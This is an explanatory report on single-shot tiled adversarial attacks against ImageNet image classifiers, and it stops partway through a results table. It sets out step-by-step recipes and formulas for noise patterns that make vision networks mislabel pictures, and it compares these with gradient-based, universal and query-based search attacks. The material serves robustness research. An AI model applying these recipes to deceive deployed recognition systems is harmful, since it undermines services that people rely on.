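# Single-shot tiled adversarial attacks on image classifiers

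## Image classifiers and small changes to their inputs

A single-shot tiled adversarial attack adds one random pattern of squares to a picture to make an image classifier mislabel it. The pattern brightens or darkens each square by the same small amount. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (October 2019), Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, of Université Paris-Dauphine and Facebook AI Research, reported that such a pattern often changes the label a standard network gives, even though the attacker knows nothing about the network. They came across the effect while building a different attack that improves its pattern over many attempts.

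### From pixel values to a label

A digital colour picture is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In a greyscale picture, 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Meunier and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels becomes a list of 268,203 numbers in that range.

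A classifier takes that list and computes a score, called a logit, for each class it can predict. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i on image x, the predicted label is the class i with the largest f_i(x). Many programs first apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The resulting values are positive and sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the prediction.

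Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and −2 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 55%, 45% and 0.1%, and the label is cat. If a change to the pixels lowers the cat score by 0.15 and raises the dog score by 0.15, the label becomes dog. The scores have barely moved, but the label depends only on which one is highest, so an attacker only has to get another class's score above that of the top class.

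In the networks that Meunier and colleagues tested, most of the work between pixels and logits falls to convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the grid along and does the same again, with the same weights, until it has covered the whole picture. (For a colour picture the filter has a separate grid for each colour, and the network adds the three sums.)

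Engineers designed the Sobel filter, for example, by hand to find edges. Its left column holds −1, −2, −1, its middle column zeros, and its right column 1, 2, 1. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with 0.4 all down the left column and 0.5 all down the right, the output is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges but not to flat areas. Modern networks learn their weights from data, but Birchfield notes that the filters in the first layer often resemble edge and blob detectors, whatever the task. Later layers apply more filters to the outputs of earlier ones, with a simple nonlinear step in between. Occasional pooling steps shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. The last layer combines the remaining values into logits.

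### Adversarial examples and the noise budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that a network misclassifies, made by slightly altering one it classifies correctly. The array of numbers added to the original is called the perturbation. The researchers used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a correctly classified picture a wrong label of their choosing. With AlexNet, a leading network of the time, they got a series of unrelated pictures labelled "ostrich" by making changes too faint to notice.

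Szegedy and colleagues thought random noise was a poor way to find adversarial examples, which they pictured as small pockets in the space of images that are hard to find by random sampling. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The 2019 finding does not fit this picture well, at least for noise that comes in squares.

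To compare attacks, researchers fix how large a perturbation may be. The limit that matters here is the ℓ∞ limit (read "ell-infinity"), also called the max-norm limit, which caps the largest change to any single pixel value. For a perturbation τ with entries τ_i, the condition is

max |τ_i| ≤ ε,

where ε is the noise budget. With ε = 0.05, the conversion to the 0–255 scale is 0.05 × 255 = 12.75, or about 13 grey levels. A pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between roughly 107 and 133. Meunier and colleagues also tried budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which come to about 2.6, 7.7 and 25.5 levels.

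The cap applies to each value separately, so a perturbation may change all 268,203 of them by the full ε. This makes ε at best a rough guide to what a person would notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that because an 8-bit image file discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Its best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding after the network converted it to real numbers. A cap of 0.05 is nearly thirteen times the 1/255 step, so the precision argument does not cover it. The view that a classifier should ignore noise of this size needs another justification, such as the fact that people still recognise the object.

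### Why direction matters: the input gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how such small changes can matter. In the simplest classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. For n = 268,203, m = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, that is about 13, easily enough to overturn a prediction. If the attacker still moves every value by ε but chooses each sign independently at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel and the expected change is zero. If all the weights are of similar size, the typical change is around ε × m × √n, or 0.03, which is about five hundred times smaller.

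Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They concluded that noise with zero mean and no correlation between pixels will often have "essentially no effect".

To line up the signs in a real network, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss measures with a single number how badly the network did on an image whose true label is known. A common choice is the cross-entropy, −log P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the softmax probability of the true label y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value alone increases slightly. Brightening a pixel therefore raises the loss if the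 entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) similarly describes the gradient as determining whether to increase or decrease each pixel's intensity.

Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights or the input image. Training uses the weight gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the image gradient to change the image in a way that increases the loss.

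### What the attacker knows and wants

Backpropagation requires the network's weights, which an outsider usually does not have. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Each submission is called a query. Some systems return scores for the classes, while others return only the final label, which gives the attacker less information. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the weights.

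Meunier and colleagues call the white-box setting unrealistic because commercial recognition services show their users only results. NIST agrees that the setting's assumptions are very strong, but says it is useful for testing a system against the worst case. Drawing a random pattern requires less access than the white-box or black-box setting allows, since it needs no weights or queries. A single query is enough to check whether the pattern works.

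Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for one wrong label chosen in advance, as with the ostriches, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack therefore has 999 acceptable outcomes instead of one. Meunier and colleagues treated targeted attacks as much harder, allowing their search methods 100,000 queries per image, compared with 10,000 for untargeted attacks. Random squares cannot steer a classifier towards a chosen label, so the single-shot result applies only to untargeted attacks.

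### ImageNet and the three networks

The pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 an annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images. Researchers usually mean this subset when they report "ImageNet accuracy". The main measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring class matches the label.

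Meunier and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks from the software library PyTorch, all already trained on ImageNet. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers with 3 by 3 filters. Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one 5 by 5 filter but use fewer weights. The version here adds batch normalisation, which rescales the intermediate values to keep training stable. ResNet50 has 50 layers, and its residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, allow it to work at that depth. InceptionV3 applies filters of several sizes to the same input and joins the results. It also takes larger pictures than the other two, in line with the 299 by 299 inputs in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). The accuracies and weight counts below are from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*.

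| Network | Input size | Numbers per image | Top-1 accuracy | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 77.3% | 27.2 million |
| ResNet50 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 76.1% | 25.6 million |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 73.4% | 138.4 million |

The ResNet50 row is for the older of two sets of weights that PyTorch offers for the same architecture. The newer set reaches 80.9%. Since "ResNet50" names the architecture, a result about it strictly applies only to the set of weights that was tested.

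In 2019 Meunier and colleagues could describe these networks as close to the state of the art, but they are now outdated. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, and gives 85.5% as the best earlier figure for a convolutional network. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured 90.1% for a network called EVA-02 on 625 of the 1,000 classes. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a network whose main body stays fixed while a simple final layer learns the ImageNet classes. These set-ups differ too much to rank the newer networks against each other, but all of them are much more accurate than the three in the table.

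### Counting successes

Even the best of the three networks mislabels more than a fifth of unaltered photographs, so an attack's success rate has to account for these errors. With an accuracy of 73.36%, VGG16 would get about 2,664 of 10,000 ImageNet images wrong before anyone added noise. If every wrong answer counted as a success, a perturbation of all zeros, which changes nothing, would score 26.6%. Meunier and colleagues therefore count only the images that the network first classified correctly, here 7,336. If a pattern turned 3,000 of those into errors (again an invented number), its success rate would be 3,000 / 7,336, or 41%. Images that the noise changes from a wrong label to the right one are not counted. Each network also has its own set of eligible images, so the success rates for two networks may be based on slightly different images.

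"Correct" here means matching the single label ImageNet gives each image. Kisel and colleagues cite earlier estimates that about 20% of the labels in the validation set, the part of ImageNet that researchers test on, are wrong, and that 15–21% of its images contain objects from more than one class. Some classes are also near-synonyms, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop". If noise changes a network's answer from one of these to the other, the attack counts as a success, though few people would call the new answer a mistake. It is unclear how much this adds to the 2019 success rates. It probably matters most for pictures on which two logits were already nearly tied, since those take the least noise to flip.

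## What a tiled perturbation is

An attacker can draw tiled noise before seeing the picture it will go on. The recipe needs only the picture's dimensions, a noise budget ε and a number of tiles. Meunier and colleagues divide the image into equal square tiles and give each tile +ε or −ε, with probability one half for either. In steps:

1. Choose n, the number of tiles along one side.
2. Lay an n by n grid over the image.
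3. Toss a fair coin for each tile to pick +ε or −ε. In a colour picture, toss separately for red, green and blue.
4. Add the chosen value to every pixel in the tile.
5. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

To write this as a formula, take an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, and number its rows i and columns j from 0. Pixel (i, j) belongs to tile (a, b), where

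a = ⌊n·i / H⌋ and b = ⌊n·j / W⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. If s_{a,b,c} is the result of the coin toss for tile (a, b) in colour channel c, either +1 or −1, then the perturbation and the attacked image are

τ_{i,j,c} = ε · s_{a,b,c}

x′_{i,j,c} = min(1, max(0, x_{i,j,c} + τ_{i,j,c})).

For example, a greyscale picture of 4 by 4 pixels with n = 2 has four tiles, each 2 pixels wide, and needs four coin tosses, one per tile. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the coins give plus for the top left and bottom right tiles and minus for the other two.

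| Row | Original | Perturbation | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.70, 0.71 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.65, 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.72, 0.74 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.67, 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.90, 0.93 | −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | 0.45, 0.47, 0.95, 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.51, 0.94, 0.98 | −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | 0.00, 0.46, 0.99, 1.00 |

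Clipping affects two pixels in the bottom row, which would otherwise have values of −0.02 and 1.03. Everywhere else, the change is exactly 0.05 and the detail inside each tile remains. For example, the top left pixel is still 0.02 darker than its neighbour to the right. The noise itself changes only at the border between two tiles with opposite signs, where it jumps by 2ε.

Every value in an attacked image must stay between 0 and 1, so a value of 1.03 would not be valid. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) states this requirement and enforces it by clipping, which Meunier and colleagues do not mention. Clipping weakens the noise on very bright and very dark pictures. For example, on a pure white background, every tile given a plus sign is unchanged.

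Tiled noise changes every pixel value by the maximum the budget allows, except where clipping reduces the change. The set of all perturbations within the budget forms a box, so perturbations that change every value by the maximum are called corners. The most damaging perturbation for a weighted-sum classifier is also a corner, but a random draw has almost no chance of producing it.

### Counting the coin tosses

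Pixel noise, the untiled version, uses a separate coin toss for each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour picture. Using 50 tiles per side reduces the number of tosses to 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500, about 36 times fewer, and using 30 reduces it to 2,700, about 99 times fewer. Even 7,500 tosses allow 2^7,500 possible patterns, a number with 2,258 digits.

Tiled noise takes fewer coin tosses than pixel noise, but before clipping the two perturbations are the same size. Both change every value by exactly ε, so both have a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of ε × √268,203, or about 25.9 for ε = 0.05. If a network classifies images correctly under one but not the other, the arrangement of the signs must be the cause.

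The width of a tile in pixels depends on the network's input size as well as on n.

| Tiles per side | Average width at 299 pixels | Average width at 224 pixels | Coin tosses, colours separate | Coin tosses, colours sharing a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.98 | 4.48 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 9.97 | 7.47 | 2,700 | 900 |

Neither 50 nor 30 divides 299 or 224 evenly, so the tiles cannot all be the same size. With 50 tiles per side, the formula above divides a 299-pixel image into 49 columns 6 pixels wide and one column 5 pixels wide, a difference that hardly matters. It divides a 224-pixel image into 24 columns 5 pixels wide and 26 columns 4 pixels wide, so many of the tiles are slightly oblong. The difference in input size matters more, because at 50 tiles per side the tiles are about 6 pixels wide for InceptionV3 and about 4.5 for VGG16.

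### Gaps in the 2019 description

Meunier and colleagues report results for the values 30 and 50, but they label the column "# of tiles" in most of their tables and "Tile size" in one. The two readings describe very different noise. If 50 were a tile's width in pixels, a 299-pixel-wide image would have only about six tiles per side.

Their experiments on pictures 32 pixels wide show that the number is a count of tiles per side. They used the values 10, 20 and 32. If these were tile widths, 32 would make the whole picture a single tile, and 20 would not fit even twice. With 32 tiles per side, each tile is one pixel, which gives pixel noise, a natural baseline. The values can't be totals for the whole picture either, because none is a square number, as a grid with equal sides requires. Later researchers also read the number as a count per side. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial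 attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows an attack on InceptionV3 built from a 50 by 50 grid with a budget of 0.05.

It is harder to tell whether the three colour channels of a tile share a sign. If they do, the tile can only get lighter or darker. If each channel has its sign drawn separately at random, there are eight possible shifts, and six of them tint the tile. For example, raising red while lowering green and blue leaves a faint red cast.

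The 2019 experiment probably used a separate sign for each channel. The 2025 paper defines "pixel-tiling" as enlarging a small array with separate values for each channel, and the paper that introduced tiling to this field also treated the channels separately. This is an inference from common practice, so anyone repeating the 2019 experiment would do well to try both versions.

### Where tiling came from

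Tiling began as a way to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) studies attacks on networks whose gradient the attacker cannot compute. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, querying the network to see how the loss changes, and repeating this for every other value. For InceptionV3 this takes 268,204 queries, one for each value plus one for the unaltered picture.

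Ilyas and colleagues noted that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and found that neighbouring entries of the gradient are too. An attacker can therefore estimate one number for a whole block of pixels with little loss of accuracy. Using blocks k pixels wide divides the number of unknowns by k². They used blocks of 6 by 6 pixels, or about 50 per side on a 299-pixel picture, the same grid as in the 2019 result. Adding tiling to their attack on InceptionV3 reduced the share of images on which the attack failed within 10,000 queries from 11.6% to 4.6%.

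Other groups were searching over grids at about this time. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two attacks, Parsimonious and SignHunter, that start from a coarse grid of +ε and −ε values, search for better signs, and then refine the grid. Meunier and colleagues also used tiles to shrink a search. They credit the "tiling trick" to Ilyas and colleagues, and add the observation that random tiles often fool a network without any search.

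Saving queries cannot explain that observation. Having fewer unknowns helps an attacker who searches for good values, but not one who draws a single pattern and stops. For the second attacker, going from 268,203 unknowns to 7,500 only means drawing fewer random values. If tiled noise still does more harm than pixel noise of the same size, the network must be more sensitive to blocks.

### Near relatives

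In this report, tiled noise is noise added to the whole image that has a constant value, either +ε or −ε, within each square of a fixed grid. The sign for each square is chosen purely at random. Several other kinds of image noise are similar, and some have the same name.

Pixel noise meets all of these conditions if a square may be a single pixel, which is the case n = 299 on a picture 299 pixels wide. When n = 1, the perturbation shifts every pixel by the same amount. People would not normally call either extreme tiled, and the interesting settings lie between them.

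Stripes one pixel wide fail to meet the definition of a tiled perturbation only because of their shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues start their search from vertical stripes, with a random sign for each stripe and colour channel. An image 299 pixels wide needs 897 random signs, fewer than 30 tiles per side with separate colours would need. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared horizontal stripes with pixel noise on ten ImageNet networks, using a budget of 16 grey levels, or about 0.063. The stripes fooled the networks more often however many pixels the noise covered, and the gap widened as the noise covered more pixels.

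This comparison suggests that a pattern does not have to be square to beat pixel noise, as long as many neighbouring pixels shift together. It also suggests that the effect does not depend on tinting, since all three colours in a stripe shared a sign. Neither point proves anything about squares, but the second makes the unresolved question about colour channels seem less worrying.

Squares can also go anywhere in the picture instead of on a grid. In the search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, each new square lands at a random position, and the attacker keeps it only if the network's scores get worse. The result is not a tiled perturbation, because the squares don't follow a fixed grid and chance alone doesn't decide their signs. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) changes superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Their shapes depend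 on the picture, so an attacker has to see it before dividing it up. *Regional Homogeneity* (2019) splits the image into regions and makes the pixels within each region change in similar ways, but the perturbation comes from gradients, and the changes within a region are correlated but need not be identical.

The word "tile" is most confusing when it refers to repeated textures. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo et al., 2024) uses gradients to optimise one small texture, then repeats it across and down to fill the image. The aim is a single perturbation that works on most images. The pixels within a tile differ from one another and the tiles are all the same, which is the reverse of tiled noise.

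The appearance of such a texture also matters, whereas that of random squares does not. Huang and colleagues examined one perturbation, made without any copying, that resembled coral, and ResNet50 labelled it "coral" when given the perturbation alone. With four copies of one of its more coral-like pieces pasted into the centre, it changed the labels of 84.3% of pictures, up from 80.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also repeat a pattern, but they draw it with plotting software, as concentric circles, squares or diamonds. Their attack needs no gradients, queries or training, so the attacker has to know almost as little as with tiled noise. However, the signs are not random, and the pattern varies within each tile. They also blur the original picture's fine detail before adding the pattern, so the total change depends on the picture. Their usual tile is 50 by 50 pixels, repeated six times in each direction.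 Their "50" is therefore a width in pixels, a reading that has to be ruled out for the 2019 results.

Pixelation replaces every pixel in a block with the block's average, whereas tiled noise adds a constant to the block and leaves the detail in place. In the 4 by 4 example, the top left tile holds 0.30, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.35. Pixelation would turn all four into 0.32, changing them by +0.02, 0, +0.01 and −0.03. These changes are neither equal nor random, and no budget limits them. Pixels in a block that straddles the edge between a black object and a white wall would change by far more than 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues applied pixelation to the gradient instead of the picture. They averaged the gradient over blocks and enlarged the result to full size to check how closely it still matched the original gradient.

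An adversarial patch changes only one part of the picture, but it can change each pixel there by a large amount. *LaVAN* (2018) describes visible noise in a box that covers up to 2% of the pixels and avoids the main object. On a 299 by 299 picture, that is at most about 1,788 pixels, or a square about 42 pixels wide. This is about the area of 50 of the 2,500 tiles in a 50 by 50 grid.

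## How a single-shot attack differs from gradient and search attacks

In a single-shot attack, the attacker draws one perturbation without using a gradient, a substitute network or any feedback from the target, then tests it once. Meunier and colleagues drew one tiled pattern in this way and checked whether it fooled the network.

The attacker does use a little outside knowledge. Fifty tiles per side is a sensible choice only because somebody has tested several tile counts on real networks. But that knowledge is public and isn't specific to the target, so the attack still counts as single-shot.

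Testing only once matters more. An attacker who draws a new pattern after every failure is using feedback, one yes-or-no answer per query. If each draw worked 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of five draws would work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real draws are not independent, because some pictures are classified correctly under almost any pattern. In the 2019 tests, InceptionV3 still labelled most pictures correctly after thousands of redraws. Whether or not retries help much, a success rate that allows them does not measure single-shot success.

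### One gradient step, or many

The name is easy to confuse with "single-step", which describes an attack that uses the gradient once. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L at the original image x, with true label y, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

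The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The resulting perturbation looks a lot like pixel noise, with +ε or −ε at every value, except that the signs come from the gradient instead of being chosen at random.

For a classifier that computes a weighted sum, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on such a classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deeper network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot. For example, if a pixel value starts at 0.50, ε is 0.05, and the loss peaks at 0.52, FGSM moves the value past the peak to 0.55.

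Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. With α = 0.01, the pixel in the example would go to 0.51, then 0.52, and then hover around the peak. If the loss kept rising instead, the pixel would reach 0.55 after five steps and the projection would hold it there. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and steps downhill.

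Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. They tried 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures and found that the final losses were very similar, although the final perturbations were about as far apart as random points. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The loss was much higher at PGD's end points than at random points, and it stayed considerably higher even along a straight line between two end points.

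PGD with zero steps would be a single-shot attack with untiled noise, so comparing it with full PGD shows how much the gradient normally adds. The comparison used small images, though, and a random tiled pattern may be a better starting point than untiled noise.

### Substitute networks and universal perturbations

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can train or download another network for the same task, run PGD on it, and hope the result also fools the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box methods, states that attackers without full access must rely on either queries or a substitute network. Random tiled noise uses neither, so it doesn't fit either category.

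The closest relative is probably the universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a perturbation v that stays within a size limit and satisfies

P( label of x + v ≠ label of x ) ≥ 1 − δ

for images x drawn at random, where δ is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. Once the pattern exists, using it is as easy as using tiled noise. The attacker adds it to a new picture and needs no further access to the network.

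Building the pattern v takes much more work. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever an image x still gets its original label after v is added, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough samples. With 10,000 samples and a limit of 10 grey levels (about 0.039), the resulting patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. Patterns also worked on networks they weren't built for, and one built for VGG19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five others.

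These figures count every changed label, even on images the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite the same measure as the success rate in the 2019 result.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried random noise without tiles. On the CaffeNet network, it changed 10% of labels, against 85% for a universal perturbation of the same Euclidean length. They then collected the smallest fooling perturbations for many images, found the 100 main directions these shared, and drew a random combination of those directions. This changed nearly 38% of labels on new images. Random noise can therefore fool a classifier fairly often if the attacker draws it from the right small family of patterns. Tiled noise also comes from a small family, but the attacker can choose that family without examining the target.

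A single-shot attack's success rate also sets a minimum for the best universal pattern, meaning a single pattern reused on every picture. Suppose an attacker draws fresh tiled noise for each picture and succeeds on 40% of them. Because the draw doesn't depend on the picture, fixed patterns drawn the same way must also succeed on 40% of pictures on average, so some must do at least that well. An attacker could look for an especially good pattern by testing many on a network, but that would be optimisation rather than a single-shot attack.

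### Turning tiled noise into a search

Meunier and colleagues' main attack uses the network's scores to improve its pattern. They wanted to use general-purpose optimisers for this attack that need only a function's value, not its gradient. The optimiser has to find a perturbation τ within the budget that maximises the loss L(f(x + τ), y), where f(x + τ) is the network's scores. Many optimisers, however, are designed to search over all real numbers and can't take a budget into account. Meunier and colleagues solved this problem in two ways.

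The continuous version replaces τ with ε · tanh(τ):

maximise L(f(x + ε · tanh(τ)), y) over all real τ.

The function tanh maps any real number into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled by ε = 0.05, it turns a value of 1 into a change of 0.038 and a value of 3 into a change of 0.0498, so the optimiser can propose any real number without the change exceeding ε. With tiling, it needs only one value per tile and colour channel.

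The discrete version allows only +ε and −ε. Instead of searching over the signs directly, the optimiser adjusts two numbers, a and b, for each tile. They set the probability of a plus sign:

P(+ε) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Raising a makes a plus sign more likely, and raising b makes a minus sign more likely. The paper prints this version as a minimisation, but the loss has to be maximised, as in the continuous version. The search begins with a and b centred on zero, where both signs are equally likely. Its first query is therefore a draw of tiled noise, as in the single-shot attack, and later queries are attempts to improve on that attack.

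### Evolution strategies

The simplest optimiser they used is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which keeps one current solution and tests one variation at a time. For the continuous version it works like this:

1. Set m, the current value for every tile, to 0 and the step size σ to 1.
2. Draw a random number X for each tile and form the candidate m′ = m + σX.
3. Convert m′ into noise with ε · tanh(m′), add it to the picture and query the network.
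4. If the loss is at least as high as before, replace m with m′ and double σ. Otherwise keep m and divide σ by 2^(1/4), about 1.19.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Four failures cancel the effect of one success on the step size σ, so σ holds steady when one candidate in five is an improvement. Here are three queries on an invented two-tile picture, with a starting loss of 0.30 and an ε of 0.05.

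| Query | σ | Candidate | Noise on the two tiles | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20, −0.40 | +0.042, −0.019 | 0.45 | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20, 1.40 | +0.010, +0.044 | 0.35 | Discard |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.70, −2.25 | +0.047, −0.049 | 0.80 | Keep |

The noise is already close to the limit on both tiles after the third query. This is typical, since the most damaging perturbations tend to use the whole budget. Long jumps help the noise get close to the limit because tanh only reaches 1 at infinity. Meunier and colleagues got better results when they drew X from a Cauchy distribution, where about 20% of draws lie more than 3 from zero, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. With 50 tiles per side, switching from normal to Cauchy draws raised the success rate on InceptionV3 from 92.8% to 97.3%.

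CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) tests a whole batch of candidates before each update. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, briefly describes it. The algorithm draws the batch from a normal distribution, ranks the candidates, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better half, giving the best ones the most weight. It also adjusts the covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together. If good candidates often brighten one tile while darkening its neighbour, later batches will tend to do both.

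The matrix requires the most computing resources. It has about 56 million entries for the 7,500 values of a 50 by 50 grid, which a computer can handle, but it would have 72 billion for all 268,203 pixel values. A variant called diagonal CMA-ES uses fewer resources because it ignores the links between tiles and stores only one number for each value.

### What the searches achieved

Meunier and colleagues tested these methods on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. The results for InceptionV3 appear below, along with those for two earlier attacks. Bandits is the attack by Ilyas and colleagues.

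| Attack | Tiles per side | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, Cauchy (1+1) | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 63 |
| Continuous, diagonal CMA-ES | 50 | 98.7% | 623 | 191 |
| Continuous, CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| Discrete, diagonal CMA-ES | 50 | 97.4% | 485 | 38 |
| Discrete, diagonal CMA-ES | 30 | 97.7% | 424 | 20 |
| Parsimonious | – | 98.4% | 702 | 222 |
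| Bandits | 50 | 95.1% | 995 | 249 |

The average query counts appear to leave out the pictures on which an attack failed. Powell's method, a badly suited optimiser, succeeded on 7.3% of pictures and averaged 4,578 queries. If each failure had counted as 10,000 queries, its average would have been above 9,000. An attack can therefore look fast partly because it fails on the hardest pictures, so query counts are only meaningful alongside the success rate.

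The discrete method with 30 tiles per side needed 424 queries on average, but half of its successes took 20 or fewer. The average is much higher because a minority of images took hundreds or thousands of queries.

On VGG16 the same method had a median of 2 queries. CMA-ES makes no adjustments until it has scored a full batch, so the first two queries are both random draws of tiled noise. The attack therefore fooled the classifier on about half of the images before any search began, which means a single draw must fool it on at least about a quarter of them.

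With less noise, the attack depends more on the search. On InceptionV3 with ε = 0.01, the discrete method's median rose to 849 queries and its success rate fell to 71.3%. The continuous CMA-ES version succeeded 80.4% of the time, which fits the prediction by Meunier and colleagues that intermediate values would be useful when the noise budget is small.

For the targeted attacks, Meunier and colleagues raised the limit to 100,000 queries and chose a wrong label at random for each of 1,000 pictures. Continuous CMA-ES succeeded every time but needed 6,662 queries on average. The discrete method with 50 tiles per side succeeded on only 64.2% of the pictures, and its median rose from 38 queries in the untargeted test to 4,619. Its quick successes in the untargeted test came from random patterns that happened to produce some wrong label, an advantage it lost when it had to produce a specific one.

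### Square Attack

Later in 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues published an attack that is simpler than CMA-ES and usually needs fewer queries. Square Attack starts from random vertical stripes and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the width of a square from a fixed schedule.
2. Put the square at a random position in the picture.
3. Pick +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel, and overwrite the existing noise inside the square with that value.
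4. Query the network and compute the margin, which is the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label.
5. Keep the new square if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise restore the old noise. Stop once the margin is negative, because the label is then wrong.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, so on a picture 224 pixels wide they are about 50 pixels across. The schedule halves their area after 10 queries, again after 50, and six more times by query 8,000, when the squares are about 3 pixels across. As the squares shrink, the attack moves from broad changes to fine corrections.

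Andriushchenko and colleagues call this method random search and distinguish it from sampling random points within the budget. A single-shot attack is closer to random sampling.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the same three networks, budget and query limit as in 2019. Each cell below gives the results for InceptionV3, ResNet50 and VGG16 in that order.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
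|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous CMA-ES, 50 tiles | 99.2%, 100%, 99.9% | 630, 270, 219 | 259, 143, 107 |
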